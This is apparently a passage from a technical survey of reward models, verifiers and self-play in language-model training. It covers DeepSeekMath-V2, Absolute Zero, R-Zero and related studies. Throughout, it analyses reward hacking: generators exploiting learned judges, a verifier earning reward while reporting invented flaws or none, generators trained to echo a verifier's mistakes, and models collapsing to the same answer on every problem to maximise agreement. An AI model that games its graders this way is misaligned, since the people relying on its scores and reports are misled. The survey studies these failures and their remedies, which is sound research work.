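The benefit of retraining the judge on its own labels fades because those labels contain no new information about which images are good. By the end of a round, the generator produces many images that the judge overrates. The judge then labels these images as good, and retraining on those labels reinforces its errors.

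Updating the judge works better when the labels come from an outside source. In a small programming experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sampled 512 programs per round and selected the 32 that a learned judge rated highest. With a frozen judge, the true reward of the best selection fell from 0.154 to 0.125 over ten rounds. When the researchers ran the 32 programs each round and retrained the judge on the results, the true reward roughly doubled, to 0.306.

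### Locking the judge and scoring one image in sixteen

To repair the loop, Chen and Pan let the judge share the generator's weights for the first 250 steps, then freeze a copy to use as the judge for the rest of training. This removed 89% of the extra gap that sharing had caused between the model's own scores and the outside ones. A judge using a slow running average of the shared weights, an idea close to that of *Co-rewarding*, removed less than half of it.

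The locked judge remained exploitable. The outside score fell by 0.54 standard units with it, compared with 1.19 with the shared judge and 0.58 with one frozen from the start. The locked judge did barely better than the one frozen from the start, which casts some doubt on the 250-step warm-up that Chen and Pan justify by saying that a judge frozen at the start goes stale quickly.

The other part of the repair is to have the three outside scorers mark one image in sixteen and use their marks in place of the judge's for those images. With the locked judge, this reduced the fall in the outside score from 0.54 to 0.03. With a shared judge, the outside score still fell by 0.59 when one image in sixteen was marked, and by 0.27 when one in four was. Outside marks are much more effective when the judge isn't also changing.

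| Source of the reward | Images scored externally | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 |
| Locked judge | None | 44.9 |
| Locked judge and outside scorers | 1 in 16 | 54.4 |
| Locked judge and outside scorers | 1 in 4 | 53.1 |
| Outside scorers only | All | 51.5 |
| Separate vision-language judge only | All | 56.0 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 |

The GenEval score was highest when outside scorers marked one image in sixteen and fell as that share rose, probably because they are also imperfect judges that the generator can exploit. When they marked every image, their score rose by 1.39 standard units, about four times as much as under the full method, but the images fitted the prompts less well. The outside score is therefore poor evidence of quality in runs that train on it, and GenEval is better because it was never part of the reward.

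The full method also has the locked judge score each latent at four noise levels, so an image has to match its prompt in several blurred versions as well as the final one. This raised the GenEval score from 54.4 to 58.5 without any extra outside scoring.

A controller then decides which images get outside scores. The shared judge keeps running after the lock, but only as an alarm. When its marks are unusually far from the locked judge's, the program sends the outside scorers the three images that the shared judge most overrates relative to the locked judge. This happens on about a quarter of steps, and each step has twelve images, so about one image in sixteen gets an outside score. The program also learns how the size of the disagreement relates to the error, and uses this to correct the marks of the other nine images. A step takes 2.9 seconds, compared with 10.4 when the separate vision-language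 judge marks every image.

A more familiar remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths, from zero to strong, with five runs each. No run learned as much as the anchored run without its outside score falling. The starting model might well have produced the overrated images too, so the penalty couldn't target them and slowed all learning. These runs used the shared judge, so they don't show how a penalty would work with a locked judge.

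The repair also worked on Show-o2, a smaller model with a different design. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with only a locked judge, but rose to 79.2 with the full method. Both models generate images from continuous latents, which scoring at several noise levels requires. Text models have no direct equivalent of this scoring, although locking the judge and obtaining a few outside scores would work the same way.

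## A proof writer trained to report its own errors

In the image experiment, outside models could score any picture, so a few of their marks were enough to correct the judge. Outside marks are harder to get for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, because many have no final answer to compare with a key, and only a reader who follows the whole argument can tell whether it is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a generator and a judge together on such proofs. The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, grades proofs without a reference solution. Expert marks guide it at first, but by the end of training the model labels its own data.

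### Teaching the verifier from expert marks

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems, mainly from mathematics olympiads, and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws it finds and gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, the verifier's reward is

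R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that it follows the required format.

This reward depends only on the score, so the verifier can earn all of it while misidentifying the error. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 4 is circular. A verifier that gives it 0 but reports a nonexistent error in step 2 gets the full reward, and a generator that acted on that report would rewrite the wrong step.

### Checking the checker

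Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier on those scores. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the criticism, then rates whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating became another factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

The verifier also trained on the expert-scored criticisms, so one model learned both jobs.

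The meta-verifier checks for false alarms but not for missed errors. Its instructions tell it to accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The verifier is penalised for a missed error only through the gap between its score and the experts' score. If the experts gave a proof 0.5, a verifier that reports no flaws and scores it 1 gets a reward of 0.5, while one that gives the correct score but supports it only with invented flaws gets 0. So when the verifier can't locate the flaw, reporting nothing is safer than guessing.

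With this check in place, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave those ratings and had also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise could be judge exploitation. The unchanged accuracy is reassuring, but the verifier could have raised fewer false alarms while missing more errors. Shao and colleagues don't report the false-positive rate, which would show whether this happened.

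### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The verifier's score then became the generator's reward. However, when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Khullar's group saw similar leniency when GPT-5 wrote and rated a bug fix in one reply. DeepSeek therefore trained the generator to follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

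R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = R_score(s′, s) × R_meta(Z).

Here R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and Z is the written self-assessment. If the format is correct and the meta-verifier accepts the self-assessment, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
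| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A generator that can't find a valid proof gets a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming its proof is valid. Repairing the proof gets a much higher reward, so the formula also encourages the generator to look for flaws and fix them before it finishes.

But the formula compares the self-assessment with the verifier's score, not with whether the proof is valid. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw, a generator that reports the flaw gets 0.76, while one that claims the proof is correct gets 1. The reward for honesty therefore trains the generator to predict the verifier's score, including the verifier's mistakes.

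### How the experts leave the loop

Each round of training starts with the verifier. The generator begins as a copy of it and then trains on its scores. DeepSeek next combines both abilities in a single model, which becomes the starting point for the next round's verifier. The verifier doesn't train while the generator does, which prevents judge drift within that stage, but the generator can still learn to exploit the verifier, as with Zhou's frozen maths judge.

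DeepSeek's main defence is to retrain the verifier on the improved generator's proofs. That requires new labels, and the better the generator becomes, the harder its errors are to spot. At first, experts supplied the labels with the help of several verifier analyses per proof. DeepSeek then automated the work:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports flaws m times. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
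3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score in the batch, that score becomes the label.
4. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced expert labelling entirely.

More analyses help when the verifier detects an error only occasionally. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, more analyses won't help. The proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from that label. A shared blind spot can therefore enter the training data, and the meta-verifier won't remove it because it doesn't check for missed errors. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but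 they give no figures.

### What the results measure

Most of the published tests concern the generator. On 91 in-house problems, it outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its scores rose as it made more revisions. DeepSeek's own final verifier marked both tests, which favours a generator trained on scores from the same line of verifiers. The revision result is especially hard to interpret because marks in Pan's essay experiment also rose with revision after the essays had stopped improving.

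Experts marked the competition proofs, so those results are much stronger evidence. The final generator wrote 64 proofs per problem and, acting as verifier, analysed each one 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses and wrote a revision for each pair. The search ended after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 analyses.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
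|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On that Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the highest human score was 90. In a separate expert-marked test of 60 olympiad-style problems, the model did better than Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive with it on the harder half.

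On 20 of the 24 competition problems, the experts found the top-ranked proof complete, even though a search through hundreds of revisions per round, all ranked by one verifier, should be good at finding proofs that the verifier wrongly accepts. This is good evidence that the verifier's errors weren't easy to exploit on problems the generator could solve. With only four problems left, there is much less evidence about those it couldn't solve, where a false acceptance is more likely. On those four, the generator "typically" identified the real flaws in its proofs.

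The only ablation of the training design is the before-and-after comparison of the verifier's criticisms. DeepSeek didn't publish results for a generator trained without the self-assessment reward or without the meta-verifier, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the competition scores.

### Errors that survive eight readings

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested several of the same ideas against expert labels in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations of university-level proofs. They added one component at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs.

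| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the reasons helped, but on such a small test a gain of 4.8 points amounts to a handful of proofs. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier compared each analysis with an expert's notes on the same proof, so it could penalise missed errors as well as invented ones.

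The last two rows are the most useful for judging DeepSeek's automatic labels. A single pass accepted 23% of the flawed proofs, and all eight passes accepted 15%. So about two-thirds of the flawed proofs that got through one pass would have got through eight. If the passes had erred independently, almost none would have. Repetition catches some of this verifier's errors, but most were systematic. DeepSeek's verifier is larger and may have fewer systematic errors, and Kong's group selected proofs that were hard to judge. Still, an automatic procedure would label the flawed proofs that got through all eight passes as correct.

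Kong and colleagues also tested leading mid-2026 models as verifiers on 888 proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best proof writers but rejected only 37.9% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3%. Of the 112 false acceptances they analysed for GPT-5.5, 99 involved faulty reasoning or an incomplete argument. Those kinds of error accounted for only 28 of the 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs. The test proofs came from various models, so the two sets of errors aren't directly comparable, but a verifier can evidently miss kinds of error that it seldom makes. Some verifiers are simply poor at reading closely, which is a concern in addition to any blind spots they share with the proof writer.

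### Later versions of the design

*DeepSeekMath-V2* is hard to replicate. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) point out in *QED-Nano* that DeepSeek released neither the training data nor the reward functions, and that the method needs human judgment at several stages. They used a simpler method to train a 4-billion-parameter model, which first imitated 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained on scores from a separate, fixed judge that had a detailed marking scheme for each problem. Scores on two proof benchmarks rose during training with a fixed judge, so a generator can improve without a judge that trains alongside it. However, the proofs the small model first imitated came from a generator that had been trained with such a judge.

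DeepSeek has since removed the separation that kept the verifier fixed while the generator trained. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the generator itself judges answers to tasks that are hard to check, and training optimises both abilities jointly in the same network. The company says this design produces "highly robust scoring" but gives no measurement with the claim. In Kong's test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of flawed proofs, or 55.8% when its reasons also had to match the experts'. That is among the better results, but it can't be attributed to joint training, because the final model also learned from more than ten specialist models.

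Another option is to get labels from a program. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than verifiers trained on an established set of human labels. The experiment didn't test verifiers trained on the same proofs with labels from a language model, which would be the most relevant comparison for DeepSeek's last two rounds.

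### Critics that learn from checkable tasks

*RL Tango* (2025) alternates between training a generator and a verifier on maths problems with known answers. The two start from different 7-billion-parameter models. The verifier marks each step of a solution and then the whole, and its reward depends on whether its overall verdict matches the answer key. The generator's reward also comes mostly from the key. In the main setup, the weight on the verifier's step marks starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001 to limit reward hacking, so fooling the verifier adds little to the generator's reward.

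Even with an answer key, the verifier quickly learned to reject everything, because most early solutions were wrong. This was the opposite of Cohere's collapse, in which the model always answered yes. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions fixed the problem. Trained with the verifier, the generator averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when trained on the answer key alone.

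*RL Tango* also has the ablation that *DeepSeekMath-V2* lacks, on a small scale. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model practised joining the last letters of words, a task in which a program can check every step. Training both the generator and the verifier gave the best results. The verifier soon stopped improving when the generator stayed fixed. A generator trained with a fixed, inaccurate verifier made no progress for 20 steps and finished below one trained with no verifier, even though the answer key was still part of the reward. The experiment supports training the two together when an external signal corrects both, a condition that DeepSeek's final rounds no longer meet.

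The Chinese company Moonshot tried to extend such an anchor to tasks with no answer key. In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model answers open-ended requests and then, as critic, compares its answers in pairs using written rubrics. The critic first learns from preference data, then keeps training during reinforcement learning on the model's latest attempts at checkable tasks, such as maths and programming. Moonshot hopes that a critic that stays accurate on those tasks will also stay accurate on creative writing or advice. That is plausible, but the description of the method includes no figures for the critic's accuracy on either kind of task.

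Kimi K2's rubrics forbid self-assessment, so that the model can't win comparisons by praising its own answers, and penalise disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate". Moonshot acknowledges that this may favour answers that sound confident when the evidence is unclear. The critic may also mark an answer down for admitting a flaw, which DeepSeek's formula rewards when the verifier can confirm the flaw.

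## Code puzzles that a model sets and solves itself

Programs are a natural subject for a model that invents its own practice tasks, because running the code gives an answer that doesn't depend on the model. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way without any tasks or answers written by people. Other researchers have since replaced code execution with a vote among the model's own answers, or removed the checks on which tasks the model trains on. In many of these experiments, the model improved for a while and then got much worse.

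### A program, an input and an output

In Absolute Zero, one set of weights acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it. Ordinary software, called the executor, runs the program on the input and records the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

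Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and drops the last item, with the input [1, 2, 3]. Python runs the program and returns [3, 2], so a solver that answers [2, 1] gets no credit. On this kind of task, the solver can't earn a reward for a mistake just because the model would make the same mistake as proposer.

A task enters the training pool only if it passes three checks. The program must run without an error and return something, avoid software packages that could harm the computer, and give the same output when the executor runs it again. The last check removes most programs with random results, which have no single right answer.

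The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.75 for two successes, 0.875 for one, and 0 for none. The proposer therefore gets more reward for harder tasks, as long as the solver sometimes succeeds.

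This training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in code from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and maths benchmarks. The best comparable model trained on tasks collected by people scored 48.6. Maths scores improved most, from an average of 23.9 to 39.1, although every practice task was about code. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one.

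### A vote in place of the executor

Most maths questions in ordinary language don't come with a program to run. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the code executor with a majority vote. Its proposer and solver start as copies of one base model and train separately. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The solver then gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

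The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the label. This is highest when half of the answers match. A penalty is then subtracted for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Of the 8,000 questions in each round, the solver trains only on those whose majority answer got between three and seven of the ten votes.

A vote is most reliable when nearly all the solver's answers agree, but the reward and the selection both favour questions on which they disagree. The answers may disagree because the solver can only just solve the problem or because the wording is ambiguous, and the vote doesn't show which.

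Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the accuracy of the labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. A second measurement used Gemini as the standard and gave lower figures. It also covered a version in which the proposer and solver shared weights.

| Round | Correct labels, separate copies | Correct labels, shared weights | Maths score, separate copies | Maths score, shared weights |
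|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.5 | 43.9 |

The maths score is an average over benchmarks with known answers, on which the 4-billion-parameter starting model scored 42.6. With separate copies, the score rose for three rounds and then dropped, whereas with shared weights it peaked in the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it has set itself. Alternatively, each role's updates may have interfered with the other role, which would have the same effect on the scores.

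Wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline. A 0.6-billion-parameter model performed best after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in the third round, when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own data also reduces the variety of what it writes.

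Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, considered having the proposer supply the answer to each question. They decided against it for maths because both roles come from the same model and are equally prone to error. They used a majority vote among the solver's answers instead, which has much the same weakness but worked over their short runs. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95%, and accuracy on linear equations from 44% to 60%. In a control run that rewarded only the format of the answers, accuracy on linear equations reached 55%, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the vote.

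### Early gains and sudden collapse

Voting helps when a model's right answers agree and its mistakes are scattered. If 40% of its answers to a question are right and no single wrong answer exceeds 10%, the vote usually picks the right answer, and training makes that answer more common. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes the error more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that on complex reasoning tasks the correct answer is often in the minority.

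Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed this kind of training for longer. They used a 7-billion-parameter maths model and labelled each problem with the majority answer from 32 attempts. People wrote the problems, so there was no proposer. Trained on about 17,000 competition problems, the model at first improved as fast as one trained on the true answers, and its score on separate contests roughly doubled. That score peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of what training on the true answers eventually reached.

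Accuracy then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This degenerate convention resembles that of the multiple-choice models described earlier, which gave the same letter every time.

A model that gives the same answer to every problem reaches full agreement immediately, whereas learning to solve hard problems consistently takes much longer. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expected harder problems to cause the collapse sooner. When they trained on the one-third of problems where the original model's votes agreed most, the model kept improving through three passes over the data. R-Zero does nearly the opposite by selecting questions that split the vote.

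Taking all the labels from the original model's votes also stabilised training, with about the same performance. These labels contain the original model's errors, but the solver can't change them by changing its own answers, so it no longer gets a high reward for giving the same answer to every problem. The simplest remedy was to stop training when performance peaked, a point the researchers could find using true answers for 1% of the problems.

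The early gains don't appear in every model. When Rahman and colleagues tried majority-vote rewards on several models, only those specialised in maths improved reliably. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps.

### The same rewards with and without a filter

Absolute Zero uses the executor both to mark answers and to decide which tasks enter the pool. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested these uses separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver, with shared weights, only on predicting a program's output. When the executor filters tasks, a program must run successfully and give the same output twice to enter the pool, whereas without the filter any proposal that the software can parse is admitted.

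The solver answers each task 16 times. Under a truth reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the executor's output. Under an agreement reward, it earns the share of the 16 answers, including itself, that match it. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's accuracy on the task. An informed proposer's reward measures accuracy against the executor's output, while an uninformed proposer's reward measures it against the proposer's own prediction of the output.

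The experiment covered seven of the eight possible combinations, first in Python and then in a small language built for the purpose, which can't have been in the model's earlier training data. The small language has 15 operators, such as ADD and MAX, and works on two whole numbers. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

| Proposer | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python (start: 0.14) | Accuracy in small language (start: 0.53) |
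|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Informed | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Uninformed | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Informed | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Uninformed | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Informed | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Uninformed | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The model learned to predict Python outputs with the filter on, even when neither role's reward used the executor. Without the filter, every Python run fell below 0.01, including the one in which both rewards used true outputs. The same split appeared on separate tests of finding inputs and writing code.

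The results in the small language are less dramatic. Each score comes from 150 test expressions, so luck could explain part of the gains of 7 to 10 points over the starting model, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be luck.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

The agreement reward can be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. If 10 of the 16 answers are correct and match, each of those 10 gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625. If all 16 are the same wrong answer, each gets 16/16, or 1.0.

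Training can move the model towards the second outcome step by step. Suppose nine of 16 answers share one error and the other seven are correct. Each wrong answer gets a reward of 9/16 ≈ 0.56, and each correct one gets 7/16 ≈ 0.44. GRPO therefore makes the error more likely and the correct answer less likely, whereas a truth reward would do the opposite. Once all 16 answers match, the task provides no further training signal, so it can't correct the error.

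Pu and colleagues tracked the agreement reward minus the solver's true accuracy. In both unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, this gap reached about 1.0, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver almost always agreed with itself but was almost never right. With the filter on, the gap stayed small.

The filter doesn't tell the solver which answer is correct, but it probably helps because it removes tasks where agreement can't be informative. If a program has one definite output, careful working leads to that output, while mistakes lead to various others. A program that crashes has no output to work out, so the answers can only agree through a shared habit, such as a stock reply, and the reward strengthens that habit. Pu and colleagues report that once the solver has settled on a wrong consensus, corrupted tasks earn higher rewards than sound ones. Training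 then favours the corrupted tasks instead of gradually reducing their influence.

### Programs with ambiguous outputs

The unfiltered runs with a truth reward failed in Python for another reason. The proposer began writing programs whose outputs depended on chance, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs. A solver can trace such a program correctly and still get no reward, because the recorded output is only one of several possible outputs.

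The small language has no such programs. Its unfiltered runs with a truth reward ended at accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting 0.53, so they learned little but didn't collapse. The paper's claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for its Python runs but not for the small language. The runs with an agreement reward collapsed in both languages, so that failure doesn't require ambiguous outputs.

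The proposer's reward may have made the Python results worse. *Survive or Collapse* sets it to one minus the solver's accuracy, so a program whose output the solver never predicts correctly gets the maximum. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a task that the solver never gets right, but that rule couldn't have replaced the filter. If a program prints heads or tails at random, the solver can be right half the time, and the proposer would still get a reward of 0.5.

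Ambiguity also doesn't fully explain how far accuracy fell. If the rewards had merely become random, accuracy should have stayed near 0.14. It fell below 0.01, so the model must have learned something harmful, perhaps a reply that happened to score well on broken tasks. The experiment doesn't show what the model learned.

### How an informed proposer sped up the collapse

In Python, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the collapse faster when there was no filter and the solver had an agreement reward. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one would expect such access to make the loop safer. They explain that an informed proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's answers can most easily converge. The executor improves the proposer's estimate of difficulty, but the solver's reward still doesn't depend on whether its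 answers are correct.

The uninformed proposer's reward may partly explain this. It counts the solver as wrong whenever the proposer and solver disagree, so the proposer can earn a high reward by predicting the wrong output for an easy program. The reward therefore does little to encourage clean programs. An informed proposer can't gain in this way.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. It comes from the speed of two Python runs that ended at almost the same accuracy, and the paper reports no repeat runs. In the small language, the run with the informed proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. With the filter on, an informed proposer did no harm in either language.

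### Letting some bad tasks through

In a further set of runs, neither role's reward used the executor, and the filter admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed its test. When it admitted 5% of the failed programs, accuracy in Python fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 when the filter admitted 20%, but only 0.004 when it admitted 40%.

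So the training data showed a problem long before the test scores did. A developer who watched only the average over a broader mix of tests would have missed the collapse. At the 40% setting, when the model could hardly predict any outputs, that average was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

Earlier theory about noisy marking suggests that training on a fixed set of tasks can tolerate much more noise than this. In self-play, bad tasks also change the proposer, which may then write worse ones. This is a reason to expect self-play to tolerate less noise, though the comparison is loose because admitting a bad task is not the same as marking an answer wrongly.

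The exact thresholds are uncertain. Pu and colleagues also trained a model with the strict filter for 150 steps and then began admitting 5% of failed programs. By step 500 its accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the model that kept the strict filter throughout. Yet the model trained with 5% of failed programs admitted from the beginning had done almost as well as the strict one. Perhaps admitting failed programs later in training is more harmful, but runs may also differ a lot by chance.

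### The filter is an external anchor

In the run that used the uninformed proposer and the agreement reward, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67, although neither reward contains a true output. But Python ran every proposed program twice, and the model could learn only from programs that passed this filter. Because the filter is an external anchor, the result doesn't show that a closed loop is safe. It does show that a little outside evidence about the tasks can be enough to raise accuracy, even without any evidence about the answers.

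R-Zero also filters its tasks, by counting the solver's own votes. Removing this filter lowered R-Zero's average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter provides no outside evidence, and it didn't stop the labels from deteriorating or the maths score from eventually falling. Unlike the filter in *Survive or Collapse*, it can't reject a task that the model wrongly considers sound.

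Pu and colleagues conclude that developers should focus more on which tasks enter training and less on how they score the answers. This seems right for Python, because a simple test removes most of the tasks that cause trouble. There is no equally simple test of whether a maths question in plain English has one definite answer. For open-ended questions, developers usually have to use a learned judge instead of an executor.

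In the programming version of *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer writes five tests for each problem, and the solver's reward is the share its program passes. A computer runs the tests, but the model supplies the expected results, so if the proposer misunderstands its own problem, a solver with the same misunderstanding passes. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 32% to 39%, so the tests were at least good enough to help.

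### What the proposer adds

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, reran Absolute Zero on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They collected 800 tasks from different stages of training and had the same models attempt all of them. Tasks from later stages were harder, which is what the proposer's reward encourages. The paper calls the proposer the critical component for improvement, but rising difficulty alone doesn't show how much of the solver's progress depends on the proposer.

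Zhao's group measured more directly how much training the proposer matters. With a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained the model only to solve tasks and used prompting alone to have it propose them, it still reached 45.4, which is four-fifths of the gain. When they kept training the proposer but stopped showing it examples of earlier tasks, the score was 43.8. The examples come with an instruction to write something different, so variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer.

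Training the proposer made more difference in R-Zero. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the maths score rose from 42.6 to 45.0 with an untrained proposer and to 49.9 with a trained one. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 48.6 to 52.1 with an untrained proposer and to 53.7 with a trained one. The larger model could evidently write useful questions without much training.

The best target for difficulty isn't clear either. When Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward like R-Zero's, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design. They also found that the model's outputs stayed more varied when the proposer wasn't trained.

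Even when an executor supplies correct answers, the loop may mostly make existing abilities more reliable. In tests by Chae and colleagues, the trained model did better than the original when each was allowed only a few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original caught up and did slightly better, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

A proposer can also run out of useful tasks. In the strictly filtered Python runs of Pu and colleagues, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by repeating old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of new proposals were entering the pool. Admitting failed programs didn't help, because the solver lacked tasks at the right level. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this in R-Zero's loop by showing the proposer questions written by people and mixing human questions into the solver's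 training. Increasing the reward for difficulty is less promising, since a proposer can earn it with problems that are hard only because they are contrived.

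## A theorem prover that invents its own practice problems

A proposer can fill training with contrived problems even when the checker never makes a mistake. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using theorems written for the proof checker Lean. They wanted to know how many theorems from a fixed, difficult set a model could prove if self-play ran for much longer than in earlier work. To keep the invented problems useful, they added a third role, a guide that scores each problem for relevance and clarity.

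### Three copies of one prover

All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs. The solver and the proposer, which the paper calls the conjecturer, then train separately, each with its own weights. The guide stays frozen, so training the solver can't make the guide more lenient.

The guide is a fine-tuned copy of the starting model. The starting model gave ratings in the required format only 55% of the time, so the researchers trained the guide on 2,048 well-formatted ratings from GPT-4.1 mini. They only wanted to correct the format, but the guide may also have picked up some of GPT-4.1 mini's standards.

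The targets are 3,323 theorems from a public collection of maths problems that software had translated into Lean. Bailey's group removed theorems that existing provers could easily prove, along with many that appeared to be false. In each round, the proposer takes each target the solver hasn't yet proved and writes one simpler, related theorem. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each invented theorem, and Lean checks them all. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

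### The proposer's reward

The proposer's reward for an invented theorem is a product of two factors:

R = R_solve × R_guide.

The first factor works much like the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero. It is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but it is zero if the solver never succeeds or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch.

For the second factor, the guide gives three ratings. Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how much the new theorem would help with the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4 and applies to the theorem's conclusion. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

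R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero.

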